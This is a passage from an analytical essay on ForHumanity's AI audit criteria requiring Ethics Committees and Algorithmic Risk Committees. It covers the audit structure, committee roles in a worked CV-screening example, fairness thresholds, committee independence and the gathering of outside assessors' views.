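# ForHumanity's required governance bodies: ethics committees and algorithmic risk committees

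## ForHumanity's audits and the case for required committees

ForHumanity, a public charity in the United States with a sister association in France, writes audit rules for artificial intelligence. Its volunteers draft lists of requirements that an outside auditor can check one by one. These include a requirement that the audited organisation have two standing bodies. An Ethics Committee decides moral questions about a system, and an Algorithmic Risk Committee must ensure that the organisation finds and treats the system's risks. The rules cover what ForHumanity calls AAA systems, meaning any AI, algorithmic or autonomous system together with its data, hardware and the people who oversee it. More than 3,200 people had contributed to the work by July 2026, according to ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026).

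In *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, an interview on the Pondering AI podcast, ForHumanity's founder, Ryan Carrier, described a 25-year career at Standard & Poor's, the World Bank, a Wall Street trading desk and finally his own hedge fund, which built AI to help manage money. He was winding up the fund in 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist messages within a day of its release. In finance, Carrier was used to every decision passing through risk management, and he saw nothing like it in technology. He started ForHumanity that year with "no money and no plan", and modelled it on financial audit.

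### Writers, auditors and auditees

ForHumanity's scheme, the Independent Audit of AI Systems, divides the work among parties that must be separate. ForHumanity writes the criteria but does not conduct audits. An independent certification body performs the audit, issues the certificate, and is liable if it falsely certifies compliance. The organisation under audit (the auditee) supplies documents showing that it meets each criterion. It may hire a consultant to help it prepare, but the same consultant may not audit it. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) places two public authorities above these parties: an accreditation service that vets the certification bodies, and a government or regulator that approves the criteria. ForHumanity also trains and examines individual auditors for a fee, and licenses its criteria to firms that want to use them commercially.

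Each criterion has two possible results, compliant or non-compliant, so no auditor can certify an organisation as partially compliant. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* attributes this to auditors' liability for the final report, which leads them to presume failure when a criterion is vague. Each criterion must therefore leave no room for the auditor's judgement.

The conditions for passing a criterion depend largely on its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an auditee can pass either by complying or by documenting that it accepted the risk of not complying, and why. "May" marks a free choice, which the auditee passes by recording what it chose and the pros and cons. For "should" and "may" criteria, the auditor can therefore find an organisation compliant because it made and recorded a decision in the required way, whatever the merits of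 the decision.

ForHumanity publishes schemes for privacy law, the EU AI Act, children's services, hiring tools and many other areas. *CORE AAA System Governance* is the prerequisite for all of them. It has one version for Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and another for Deployers, who acquire a system and run it. An organisation can also seek certification for a single part of its governance, and ForHumanity names Ethics Committees and Algorithmic Risk Committees among the parts with separate schemes. The charity's public list, *Projects*, lists the Ethics Committee scheme as applicable worldwide.

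### Approval and use as of late 2026

There is no known public record of a regulator approving any ForHumanity scheme. The charity has submitted one to European data authorities under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The scheme covers data controllers, the organisations that decide how and why to use personal data. In August 2026, ForHumanity still introduced it with the words "If approved". Other scheme owners have won approval, and the European Data Protection Board's register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, held 17 entries that month.

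ForHumanity sent the British version of its scheme to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. In July 2026, ForHumanity's *UK GDPR* page listed the scheme as "in progress", and the A-to-H part of the ICO's register listed three approved schemes, none of them ForHumanity's. The charity gives the same label to its *NYC Bias Audit*, a set of criteria for hiring tools that it sent to New York's city council. Volunteers have worked on a scheme for the EU AI Act since April 2021, but ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* page doesn't mention any approval for it.

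There is also no known public record of any organisation that holds a ForHumanity certificate for its systems or its committees. Individuals do hold ForHumanity credentials. The audit firm BABL AI states in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* that its auditors are ForHumanity Certified Auditors for New York's bias audits. But a credential shows what an auditor has studied, not how an ethics committee performs. Without known certified organisations to compare with uncertified ones, the case for the committees has to rest on argument.

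### The argument of *The Rise of the Ethics Committee*

*The Rise of the Ethics Committee* (Carrier, 2021) begins with the wording of recent laws. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. The UK's Children's Code, which governs online services that children use, relies on "the best interests of the child", which it defines as whatever is best for the individual child. Engineers cannot directly test a product against phrases like these.

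Carrier calls these provisions "soft law", although lawyers normally use that term for non-binding guidelines and both laws are binding. He means that nobody yet knows how courts will enforce the provisions' open-ended terms. He expects courts to treat these terms much as they treat "reasonable" or "industry-standard", in which case a company would need documents showing how it complied and would need qualified people to have made the judgment.

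His second step is that building a system involves moral decisions, whether or not the builders notice them. He calls each one an Ethical Choice. In the 2021 definition, a person is aware of a set of options concerning an automated system and judges among them by a shared moral framework, or by principles drawn from the organisation's Code of Ethics, its published statement of moral principles. The 2026 definition from ForHumanity keeps that core and specifies that the one who chooses is a natural person. Carrier lists seven instances, taken from ForHumanity's GDPR scheme and offered as a working list:

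1. proportionality assessments, on whether a system's intrusion is in proportion to its aim;
2. necessity assessments, on whether the system is the only or best solution;
3. risk analysis;
4. Diverse Inputs and Multi-Stakeholder Feedback, the collection of risk reports from people with different backgrounds and relations to the system;
5. reliability tests, on whether the system performs as specified for a stated period;
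6. validity tests, on whether its results measure what they are supposed to measure;
7. explainability.

Several of these decisions look like engineering but include a moral choice, usually about a threshold. A model's behaviour shifts as the data around it change, and, as Carrier told Pondering AI, no law sets how far it may shift before the supplier has breached the purpose agreed with the customer, so somebody has to choose the limit. ForHumanity also has the Ethics Committee set the selection rate below which a tool may be harming a group, and gives 70, 80 and 90 per cent as examples. Calculating a tool's selection rate does not settle which threshold is fair.

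The third step concerns who should choose. In Carrier's view, designers and developers have no training for these decisions and have a stake in the result. A team that has spent a year on a product has sunk costs to justify, and confirmation bias inclines it to read the evidence in the product's favour. Carrier therefore assigns every Ethical Choice to trained ethics officers, who make it when it arises rather than in a review at the end. The officers work for the company too, so he adds an outside check. He observes that companies that appoint their own ethics panels and set their own standards will conclude that they are ethical. Auditors should test the committee's work against rules that the company did not write, and the public should be able to read the disclosures.

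Carrier says existing committees fall short of this. He calls them "window dressing" and mostly ineffectual. In his account, they have many compliance lawyers and little training in ethics, and their views count for far less than shareholder value. His example is Google, which announced an outside ethics panel in 2019 and dropped it little more than a week later. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led its ethical AI research team, left in December 2020 and February 2021 respectively. Carrier writes that Google "let go" of both, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. He expects people to look back on these events as a watershed, and takes them as a sign that Google trusts untrained managers, lawyers and developers with moral questions.

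The cases fit that diagnosis badly. Gebru and Mitchell were specialists who lacked the power to hold a position against management, and more training would not have kept them in their posts. Carrier comes close to saying this himself when he blames a failure of corporate commitment rather than the people on the committees. Google's record is a reason to give ethics officers secure authority, but it is weak evidence that the problem was a shortage of trained officers.

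### Training, an officer or a committee

The two complaints against developers call for different remedies. If developers lack knowledge, the company can train them, which costs less than setting up a new body and leaves the decision with the people who know the system best. Training does not remove their stake in the outcome, since an engineer can pass an examination on sunk costs and still want to ship the product. Only the complaint about their stake supports taking the decision away from the team, and it does not show that the decision must go to several people rather than one.

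ForHumanity's audit manual lets one designated officer take over all of a committee's criteria, provided that the officer reports to the highest level of management. The board, the chief executive and the officer sign a "Duty Designation Letter" that lists the duties, and the certification report should then note that the arrangement carries more risk and is less mature. ForHumanity prefers a committee because its knowledge survives when a member leaves, its members check one another, and they can divide up a body of law too large for one person to follow. ForHumanity also acknowledges that one member can dominate a committee, that members can become an echo chamber, and that a committee is too small for true diversity.

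ForHumanity also argues that if criteria bind only "the organisation", staff can shift the blame when something goes wrong, whereas a named committee that reports to the chief executive makes it clear who was responsible. This is probably the strongest argument for a required body, because it holds even if ethics officers judge no better than engineers, and Carrier offers no evidence that they judge better. But it weakens the case for a committee over a single officer, because blame spreads more easily among six members. Ethics officers are also paid by the company whose products they assess, so moving the decision to them reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't end it.

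### Financial audit as a model

ForHumanity presents its scheme as a copy of the system that has served financial reporting for about 50 years. Financial audits are useful to outsiders largely because companies prepare their accounts under shared rules, so readers can compare one company's figures with another's. There are no such shared rules for moral judgments, and ForHumanity does not try to write them, so each company drafts its own Code of Ethics. Carrier told Pondering AI that a company has the right to set and change its own moral framework as long as it obeys the law.

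Suppose two lenders use the same model. One lender's Ethics Committee accepts an approval rate for a minority group that is 70 per cent of the majority's, the other's requires 90 per cent, and local law permits both. Both lenders can pass the audit, because each committee has trained members, follows its code and documents its reasons. Their certificates show that both followed the procedure, but not which lender treated applicants better.

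Accountants also make judgments, such as estimating how much of a debt a customer will repay, but they follow common standards, and an auditor can call an estimate wrong. A closer parallel is the audit of internal controls, which examines whether a company's procedures against error exist and work. ForHumanity itself writes of adapting financial audit into "process audits", and that narrower comparison is sound. ForHumanity also requires the Code of Ethics and the committee's report on ethical risks to be public, which partly makes up for the remaining difference because outsiders can object to them.

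The history of financial audit is also less encouraging than Carrier suggests. Where regulators will not approve criteria, he hopes for voluntary adoption, and he told Pondering AI that financial rules spread this way from 1973 to 1975, before the US securities regulator made company filings compulsory. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that English law first required audits in the mid-nineteenth century, before there was an organised profession or a uniform standard. It adds that American accountants began to organise around 1900, but independent audit took hold in the markets only after Congress, in 1933 and 1934, required public companies to publish audited statements. Carrier's dates fit the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets US accounting rules, which began work in 1973, almost forty years after audits became compulsory.

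Enron is the obvious counterexample to ForHumanity's audit model. The American energy company collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, helped it disguise its finances. According to ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit work in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting. ForHumanity blames the auditor's lack of independence, not auditing itself. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limits the consulting auditors can do for companies they audit, and ForHumanity has written a similar separation into its licences. ForHumanity also grants that fraud will always defeat a transparent system, because cheats can see from the published rules what they have to get around, and it designs its system for organisations that want to comply.

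That partly answers the objection. A ban on consulting would have removed Andersen's $27 million in consulting fees but left its $25 million in audit fees, since the auditee still pays its auditor. Under the UK scheme, the auditee also chooses which systems the auditor examines. Liability for false certificates gives auditors a reason to resist pressure from the auditee, as does accreditation where a public authority provides it. The concession about fraud also weakens the argument, because the public has least to fear from organisations that want to comply.

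The German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that lend credibility to bad practice. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment indicated perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services in the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so they are weaker than audits against somebody else's standards. ForHumanity avoids much of this problem because its criteria come from outside the company and its auditors must qualify and stay independent. On moral questions, though, the auditor holds the company to a code that the company's own committee wrote. The institute also warns that companies can end up doing only what the auditor will measure. A company required to have a committee would then train the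 members and keep complete minutes, but change little about its product.

Audits against common criteria can be strict enough to fail the algorithms they examine. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied one published framework, with ethics among its headings, to nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, and six failed. ForHumanity's criteria have no known public record of passes and failures.

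## How the two committees are composed and divide the work

The jobs of the Ethics Committee and the Algorithmic Risk Committee overlap, because a moral problem such as unequal treatment is also a risk. Often the Ethics Committee identifies a problem and the Algorithmic Risk Committee has to fix it.

### Membership

ForHumanity's *Ethical Oversight* calls for a "standing" and "empowered" Ethics Committee made up of ethics officers. These officers need training in human rights and in Algorithm Ethics, which deals with choices such as how far a model may drift from its original behaviour. They must be able to recognise and settle moral situations. ForHumanity also asks for a commitment to diversity of thought, lived experience and legally protected characteristics, and leaves the committee to define diversity for its own company.

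The committee must be "integrated" with top management. It is accountable for the Code of Ethics and for a second code on how the company acquires, uses and sells data. It must publish the Code of Ethics, the principles of the data code, and the Ethical Risk Assessment, in which it reports ethical risks and suggests remedies. Members must keep a high level of confidentiality, so the published assessment is their main way of telling outsiders about a problem.

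ForHumanity defines the Algorithmic Risk Committee as a group of employees, or an outsourced group of experts, that must make sure the company identifies, reduces, explains, monitors and documents every algorithmic risk. The required expertise depends on the system. Examples in ForHumanity's audit manual include bias, privacy, model validation, security and the calculation of residual risk (the risk that remains after treatment). Outsourcing can supply skills that a company lacks and gives the committee some independence from the product team. But outside experts still need someone inside the company to change the product, and the company can end their contract.

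ForHumanity's guidance also describes a Data Management Committee, a Testing & Evaluation Committee and a Children's Data Oversight Committee, which report to the Algorithmic Risk Committee on their own subjects.

Top management must set up the two main committees, assign their roles, and train and fund them. ForHumanity does not expect directors to handle day-to-day compliance, but holds them accountable if the system of oversight fails. Directors, committee members and developers take an awareness course of at least two to three hours a year, which covers ethical choice, excessive trust in automation, manipulative design and disability. Ethics officers need separate training because they have to decide moral questions, and the course is only enough to help developers notice them.

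The committees are less separate from the business than Carrier's argument for separation suggests. When a company buys a system, ForHumanity expects many members of the team that specified the purchase to join one or both committees afterwards. That team includes people from the business unit that wanted the system, who know it well but also have a reason to defend it. ForHumanity does not require this overlap, so a company could keep the business unit's staff off the Ethics Committee and let them give evidence to it instead.

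### Allowances for small firms

A firm of twelve people can hardly staff two committees, so ForHumanity accepts a committee "or equivalent" if the firm can show sufficient expertise and clear procedures and documents the extra risk. If an officer replaces a committee, the firm needs a separate Duty Designation Letter for each committee replaced, and all its disclosures must mention the added risk.

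The certification body drafts this letter, although it will later audit the officer's work under it. The conflict of interest is small because listing which criteria move to the officer is a clerical task. A bigger concern is that ForHumanity's rules on these letters do not address whether one officer may replace both committees. If one may, the same person could recommend a remedy and then decide that the company need not adopt it.

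### A CV-screening tool from design to decommissioning

Suppose a software company wants to build a tool that scores CVs and selects applicants for interview. The division of work in this example follows ForHumanity's *Responsibilities (illustrative) of committees in AI lifecycle* (2022), a stage-by-stage guide. The guide is illustrative, so an auditor would not test a company against it line by line.

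At the design stage, the developers propose to train the tool on clients' past hiring decisions. Both committees examine the plan and give feedback to the business and data science teams, but neither writes a report. The Ethics Committee might warn that the tool will learn old prejudices. The Algorithmic Risk Committee has a more formal role, because it approves the use of personal data. It also reviews and approves the necessity and proportionality assessments.

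This allocation is odd because both assessments are on Carrier's list of Ethical Choices, which belong to the Ethics Committee. Yet ForHumanity's July 2026 guidance also has the Algorithmic Risk Committee produce the Necessity Assessment, while the Ethics Committee is only consulted. The most basic moral question about the tool, whether anyone should build it, therefore goes mainly to the risk committee. Changes are also easiest to make at the design stage, but the public will not learn of an objection the Ethics Committee raises then unless the committee repeats it in a later report.

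Reporting begins at the data collection stage. For example, the Ethics Committee might find that few of the past hires were women, and that the tool marks down employment gaps, which often reflect time spent raising children. It would describe both problems in the Ethical Risk Assessment, recommend remedies and send the document to the Algorithmic Risk Committee. The Data Management Committee reports on whether the data are representative. Later, the Testing & Evaluation Committee adds its findings on bias, safety and security.

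The Algorithmic Risk Committee considers these reports along with its own findings and those of outside contributors. *Risk Management Process* (Carrier and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes a "risk input", whose cause is known, from a "risk indicator", whose cause is not yet known. The penalty for employment gaps is a risk input. If the tool also gave low scores to applicants from one city and nobody could explain why, that would be a risk indicator. The company would have to investigate it, and would count it as residual risk if it found no cause.

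The company then ranks the risks by severity and likelihood and chooses a treatment for each. Carrier and Narayanan list five options, which would work as follows for the employment gaps:

- **Avoid:** the company abandons the tool, or the part of it that causes the risk.
- **Reduce:** developers remove employment gaps from the scoring and test the tool again.
- **Share:** a third party, such as a client, takes on part of the responsibility for preventing or repairing the harm.
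- **Transfer:** a third party takes on that responsibility in full.
- **Accept:** the company leaves the risk in place as residual risk.

Sharing or transferring a risk can protect the company without helping the applicants. For example, an insurer that covers the company's legal costs does not help a woman who never got an interview. Since ForHumanity's stated concern is harm to people, the committee should have to show that a third party will prevent or repair the harm.

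After treatment, the Algorithmic Risk Committee checks whether the residual risk is within the company's risk tolerance, the level the company has decided to accept. It records the risks, treatments and residual risk in the Algorithmic Risk Assessment. It also writes a public report, the Data Transparency Document, on what both committees did about bias and poor data. Carrier and Narayanan add that users must learn of the residual risk so that they can make an informed choice about the system. But job applicants can rarely choose which tool an employer uses.

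When the company connects the tool to its clients' recruitment software, the Algorithmic Risk Committee sets out the risks of the connection in a release report. The Ethics Committee looks for nudging, such as a screen that steers recruiters away from low-scoring applicants by hiding them. It also assesses whether human review of the tool's selections is adequate, since a recruiter with ten seconds for each CV is unlikely to overrule the score.

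Once the tool is in use, complaints arrive through an incident reporting system. The Ethics Committee assesses the ethical risks they reveal and proposes remedies, while the Algorithmic Risk Committee treats the new risks and checks them against the risk tolerance again. When the company retires the tool, both committees consider how to prevent unplanned loss of data and how the shutdown affects the people whose data the tool holds. They also update the company's inventory of systems. The Testing & Evaluation Committee checks whether other systems depended on the tool.

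### The power to set a threshold

In this process the Ethics Committee mostly makes recommendations. Its strongest power is over the fairness threshold. Suppose that, in tests, the CV tool selects 30 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women. The women's selection rate is then 73 per cent of the men's (22 divided by 30). ForHumanity calls a ratio below the committee's threshold "adverse impact".

| Threshold | Women's rate needed if men's is 30% | Result at 22% |
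|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | Pass |
| 80% | 24% | Flag |
| 90% | 27% | Flag |

If 1,000 women apply, the tool selects 220. It would have to select 240 to pass at 80 per cent, but only 210 to pass at 70 per cent. The committee's decision therefore affects applicants, even though the tool stays the same.

A ratio also omits the size of the gap between the rates, which the committee needs to know. Rates of 3 and 2.2 per cent produce the same 0.73, but the gap is then 8 applicants in every thousand instead of 80. In a small sample, a single selection can also change whether the tool passes. In a test with 50 men and 50 women, the original rates mean that the tool selects 15 men and 11 women. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80, enough to pass at 80 per cent. ForHumanity's definition includes no minimum sample size, so a careful committee would set one together with the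 threshold.

The definition also does not specify when the committee must choose the threshold. A committee that already knows the result is 0.73 could choose 70 per cent and spare the company a delay, so it should set the threshold before the first test. ForHumanity considers a flag only a sign of possible harm, which the company still has to investigate and treat.

### What auditors accept as evidence

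ForHumanity asks auditors to look for evidence that the company gathered the relevant information, reached a decision and carried it out. For the fairness threshold, the file might start with an unbiased paper on the advantages and drawbacks of setting it at 70, 80 or 90 per cent. Minutes should outline the debate, and a further record should give the conclusion and the residual risk the company accepted. The auditor would then look for the instruction to the developers, their confirmation that they acted on it, and arrangements for monitoring the result.

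Contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals and public disclosures can count as evidence. A general policy is not enough to show that a company has implemented a procedure. Auditors can also examine records of past events, watch a process in operation or run technical tests. They may replace the prescribed type of evidence with another only if the substitute gives more assurance.

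These rules make it hard for a company to pass with a committee that never meets. They are less useful against a committee that meets and agrees to everything, because its members can write minutes describing a debate that never happened. Interviews would help an auditor detect this, especially separate interviews with members who had doubts. In July 2026, ForHumanity listed interviews with authorised staff as a possible form of testing for its procurement guidance, but let the certifying body decide whether to use them.

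### Who can stop a release

No known ForHumanity criterion gives either committee an explicit veto over a release, although the detailed criteria of the CORE schemes may go further than the published guidance. *Ethical Oversight* does not explain what an "empowered" committee may do. Under ForHumanity's 2022 lifecycle guide, the Ethics Committee recommends remedies for the Algorithmic Risk Committee to "consider".

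The Ethics Committee comes closest to a veto when a company plans to buy a system. Under the July 2026 guidance, it consults lawyers and checks the business plan for prohibited techniques, including harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, and some kinds of emotion detection at work or in education. ForHumanity also treats as prohibited any system without a validated explanation of why its inputs should predict its result. A CV tool that scored applicants by their choice of font would probably fail on that ground. The committee records the prohibition in the Ethical Risk Assessment, tells the business team to change its proposal, and adds the finding to the purchase specification as a constraint. A company would find it hard to ignore the prohibition and still pass an audit. But the prohibitions cover only a short list of techniques, so they would not stop the purchase of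 an ordinary CV tool with a ratio of 0.73.

The Algorithmic Risk Committee has more leverage. It can refuse to approve the use of personal data at the design stage, and it must ensure that residual risk stays within tolerance. Carrier and Narayanan write that many systems start out high-risk and can go into production only after sufficient mitigation. If the CV tool's residual risk exceeds that tolerance, the committee cannot properly sign off on its assessment.

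Under ForHumanity's 2026 definition, however, management sets this limit, the risk tolerance, in line with the company's appetite for risk, which depends on its strategy and business plan. Directors who want to release the tool can therefore raise the tolerance instead of reducing the risk. They would leave a record for the auditor, and perhaps for a court, but the committee's objection would still have failed. Barring management from raising the tolerance for a system already under review would close much of this gap.

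A company can also decide in advance who settles disagreements between the two committees. ForHumanity's *Committee Governance Assessment* describes a document that assigns accountability for each risk to a committee, a designated officer, the chief executive or the board. The company could name the person in that document. Otherwise the decision will probably fall to whoever is most senior.

Other designs explicitly give a committee the power to refuse. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Committee*, from Australia's national science agency, describes a committee that reviews and approves AI project proposals. IndiaAI's *Responsible AI Governance Framework*, published through an Indian government initiative, compares advisory ethics committees with committees that have governing power. An advisory committee leaves the company's power structure unchanged, but it can become a "talking shop" that finds problems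 while executives remain responsible for acting on them. A governing committee can enforce its decisions but may slow adoption. Executives may also be reluctant to join one without legal protection for decisions made in good faith.

IndiaAI's comparison offers design advice rather than evidence of how such committees have performed, so it cannot show which model works better. It does show the trade-off in ForHumanity's scheme, which gives the Ethics Committee the formal duties of a governing body but only advisory powers over most release decisions.

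### Independence

The company chooses and pays the members of its Ethics Committee, and ForHumanity requires them to support the company's moral framework even where it differs from their own. A critic would see this as a loyalty test for people who are supposed to object.

There is a reasonable case for the requirement. A judge applies laws she might have voted against, and a committee whose rulings changed with its membership would be of little use to developers. The members also write the Code of Ethics, so they can propose changes to rules they think are wrong. A member who has a duty to support the code can still argue that a product breaches it. In the CV case, an officer could cite the company's commitment to equal treatment to argue against a 70 per cent threshold.

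The requirement does more harm when the code is vague or weak. A member who believes that no company should rank people by machine would have to set that view aside if the code permitted the practice. Management can also appoint people who are unlikely to raise such objections. ForHumanity's list of characteristics for the committee does not include a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

ForHumanity relies on outside audits and publication to make up for this. The audit protects members because a manager who ignores the committee's procedures puts the certificate at risk. It offers less protection to a member who loses the argument, since an auditor does not decide who was right. Publication helps more in that case. If the committee recommends in the Ethical Risk Assessment that the company remove employment gaps from the scoring, and the company keeps them, applicants and journalists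 can ask why, provided the committee has described the problem candidly in a document that its employer will publish.

Another reply is that an ethics board does not need a court's independence, because its job is to advise. The podcast Pondering AI lists "ethics boards as advisors not activists" among the topics Carrier has discussed on it. If the board only advises, management makes the decision and takes the blame, so the adviser's salary matters less. But this is hard to reconcile with Carrier's 2021 paper, which assigned Ethical Choices to ethics officers for "examination, resolution and disclosure", because an adviser does not resolve a question if management can decide it differently. ForHumanity could keep both ideas by listing which choices the committee decides, such as thresholds, and which it only advises on.

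CEN's draft European standard *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (prEN 18274, 2025) addresses the same question for individual ethicists. It describes them mainly as advisers rather than judges of what is right, and leaves final decisions to the organisation's leadership and relevant stakeholders. It sets out the knowledge and skills an ethicist needs in areas such as ethical reasoning, mediation and auditing, but does not define levels of proficiency.

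Public enquiry on the draft standard closed in December 2025, and the final version is EN 18274:2026. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), took effect on 17 August 2026. The final wording may differ from the draft on the points below.

CEN's draft requires moral deliberation to come from an internal committee and forbids a company to leave it solely to one ethicist "or even a group of AI ethicists". ForHumanity's Ethics Committee consists entirely of ethics officers, and a small firm may replace it with one person, so both arrangements would be hard to reconcile with that rule. CEN's approach brings in people who know the product and the business, but it also gives those with a stake in the outcome a larger say. The draft also requires a contract that secures the ethicist's independence and recommends mechanisms to protect whistleblowers.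 ForHumanity could add both to its criteria without changing how the committees divide their work, and an auditor could check the contract by reading it.

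## How outside views are gathered and societal impact is tracked

Both committees work for the company, so ForHumanity also requires the company to ask a wider range of people what could go wrong. This process is called Diverse Inputs and Multi-Stakeholder Feedback, and its participants form the assessor pool. A second method, the Systemic Societal Impact Analysis, covers risks that grow as more people use a system or find it harder to stop using it.

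### Recruiting and training the assessors

The work starts before anyone builds or buys the system. The design team describes the system's purpose, context and legal basis, and the assessors first comment on whether the company needs it. *Necessity Assessment Body of Knowledge & Template* (Leong and Chung, 2026) requires that decision to include the assessors' views. For the CV-screening tool, the pool of assessors might include rejected applicants, recruiters, an employment lawyer and a blind jobseeker who sends her CV as plain text.

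The Ethics Committee decides whether the pool of assessors is complete, using the Code of Ethics and the company's diversity policy. Carrier and Narayanan assign the process and the selection criteria to the Algorithmic Risk Committee. Under ForHumanity's undated guide *Diverse Inputs and Multi Stakeholder Feedback (DI & MSF)*, the Ethics Committee also sets the minimum number of assessors. The company should include civil society groups, users and people at particular risk, and should not assume that a group adds diversity if its members bring no new perspective.

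ForHumanity's published guidance gives no number. Leong and Chung's template has a box to tick once the pool is diverse enough, but the company's own committee decides how diverse is enough.

Assessors sign a contract, promise confidentiality and declare that they have no conflict of interest. A researcher funded by the business unit that built the system would have at least a perceived conflict. The conflict-of-interest rule is hard to reconcile with *Diverse Inputs and Multi-Stakeholder Feedback*, in which Carrier (2022) wants to hear from suppliers, partners and clients, who all have money at stake. To keep its intellectual property confidential, a company may give assessors a survey or an invented scenario instead of showing them the system, but assessors who never try the CV tool cannot notice that it misreads plain-text files.

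Carrier accepts that some assessors will volunteer, but wants companies to routinely pay those who earn little or nothing. ForHumanity's guide makes the fee optional. Without pay, the pool would skew towards people with time to spare, and would probably miss many of those whom a hiring tool affects most. Payment gives assessors a reason to please the company, but a flat fee, agreed in advance and unrelated to what they report, would limit that problem.

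Carrier wants assessors to be trained in the vocabulary of AI and risk, the model, the company's ethical code and the measures of accuracy. But he admits that this teaches them "a way of thinking" and so erodes the diversity for which the company recruited them. ForHumanity's guide recommends much less training, covering only the essentials of the task and the tool, and leaving assessors free to decide what to look for. A simple safeguard would be to record each assessor's concerns before and after training, so that the company keeps their untrained reactions.

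### Rating severity and likelihood

Assessors rate each risk by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Carrier offers 15 kinds of harm as a guide to severity, starting with the worst:

1. decisions about life or death
2. physical or mental injury
3. loss of rights or freedoms
4. limits on rights or freedoms
5. limits on access to goods and services
6. discrimination
7. unfair results
8. identity theft
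9. exposure of personal information
10. a damaged reputation
11. loss of money
12. harassment or unwanted exposure
13. annoyance
14. minor repairs
15. petty disturbance

He does not insist on the exact order, because people can reasonably disagree about whether losing money is worse than losing a reputation. He cares more that assessors identify who would be harmed and whether the harm differs by characteristics such as gender or race.

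The likelihood scale has five bands: above 95 per cent, 70 to 95, 50 to 69, 30 to 49, and below 30. The lowest band has four subdivisions, ending with "less than 1%". The scale is too coarse for the worst harms, because it gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of death the same rating as a one-in-1,000 chance, which Carrier himself rightly treats as the greater risk.

The scale also lacks a unit, such as the chance of harm per user or over the system's whole life. If each of 1,000 users has a 1 per cent chance of being harmed, at least one almost certainly will be, whereas a 1 per cent chance over the system's life means that probably nobody will be. Carrier and Narayanan have the company and the assessors set both scales together, so they could specify the unit and add finer bands at the bottom.

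Before they finish, the assessors can suggest remedies. The company enters their reports in the Algorithmic Risk Assessment, even those that staff do not find credible. The Algorithmic Risk Committee decides how to treat the risks, so the assessors cannot make the company act on them. Under ForHumanity's guide, the committees later review how much weight the company gave the reports and list unresolved risks as residual risk.

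### What a larger pool can detect

Carrier's main example of a pool that was too narrow is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot whose racist messages alarmed him in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and Carrier asks how many more people Microsoft needed to involve before one of them wondered whether an online attack could corrupt it.

The example is a good argument for asking more people, but a weaker one for asking people from varied backgrounds, since a security specialist or a heavy Twitter user might have seen the danger at once. Carrier also does not show that nobody at Microsoft warned of it. If somebody did and managers went ahead anyway, asking more people would not have helped.

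Carrier bases his general argument on reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. Reinsurers hold such varied risks that two or three disasters at once will not bankrupt them, and he concludes that diversification is also the best defence against the risks of AI. A reinsurer that covers storms in Florida and earthquakes in Japan spreads its losses, because the two seldom strike together. But assessors reduce harm only by detecting a risk that the company then treats, so a flaw they all miss does as much damage whether there are 20 of them or one.

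A large and varied pool of assessors is still useful for detecting risks. If each assessor has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a certain risk, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is 0.9ⁿ. The chance that at least one spots it is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent for 10 assessors and 88 per cent for 20. Each additional assessor adds less than the one before. The eleventh adds 3.5 percentage points, and the twenty-first adds 1.2.

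The result depends heavily on the assessors noticing problems independently. If the 20 assessors fall into five groups whose members always notice the same things, they count as only five people, and the chance of spotting the problem drops to 41 per cent. One well-chosen person can also make a large difference. Suppose the blind jobseeker has a 50 per cent chance of spotting the problem with plain-text CVs. Adding her to the first 10 assessors raises the pool's chance from 65 to 83 per cent, about the same as adding seven more assessors of the original kind.

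These probabilities are invented, and there are no known published results from a ForHumanity assessor pool or from any trial comparing one with an ordinary internal review. Carrier and Narayanan propose counting the incidents that the risk assessment failed to cover, which would help. A company could also check each complaint about the CV tool against the pool's earlier reports to see which kinds of assessor had warned of the problem.

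### The lone warning

Carrier expects that combining many reports will "smooth out outliers and personal bias". But in the same paper he warns that organisations undervalue rare events with devastating effects, and says outsiders are freer to see them because they have no sunk costs. A company that smooths out the outliers could lose outsiders' warnings about such events.

Suppose 20 people assess a companion chatbot. Nineteen think the worst it can do is annoy its users, which is number 13 on the severity list. The other, a psychiatric nurse, thinks it could encourage a suicidal user to kill himself, which is number 1. The average is 12.4, between harassment and annoyance, so it barely reflects the nurse's warning.

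Averaging makes sense when assessors disagree about how often a familiar fault occurs, but not when one of them knows something the others don't. The committee could instead respond in writing to every report of a harm near the top of the list, however few people reported it. In *Proportionality Study*, Chung and Crafer (2025) similarly treat scores as inputs to the Ethics Committee's judgement of whether a system's benefits justify its intrusions, because a system can meet a numerical threshold and still do disproportionate harm.

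### Four spheres and four metrics

Some harms depend on how widely people use a system, so even a good pool may not foresee them at the design stage. *Systemic Societal Impact Analysis (SSIA)* (Carrier, 2022) calls this "a creeping risk" and compares its method to a seat-belt alarm that keeps sounding until the driver responds.

Fourie (2025), in *Beyond Risk*, cites a review of just over 100 AI safety evaluations by Griffin and Jacobs, who preliminarily found that none could reliably measure a system's societal impact. Misinformation was one of their examples. Testing the accuracy of a model's answers, or even its effect on individual users, does not show whether public opinion has shifted.

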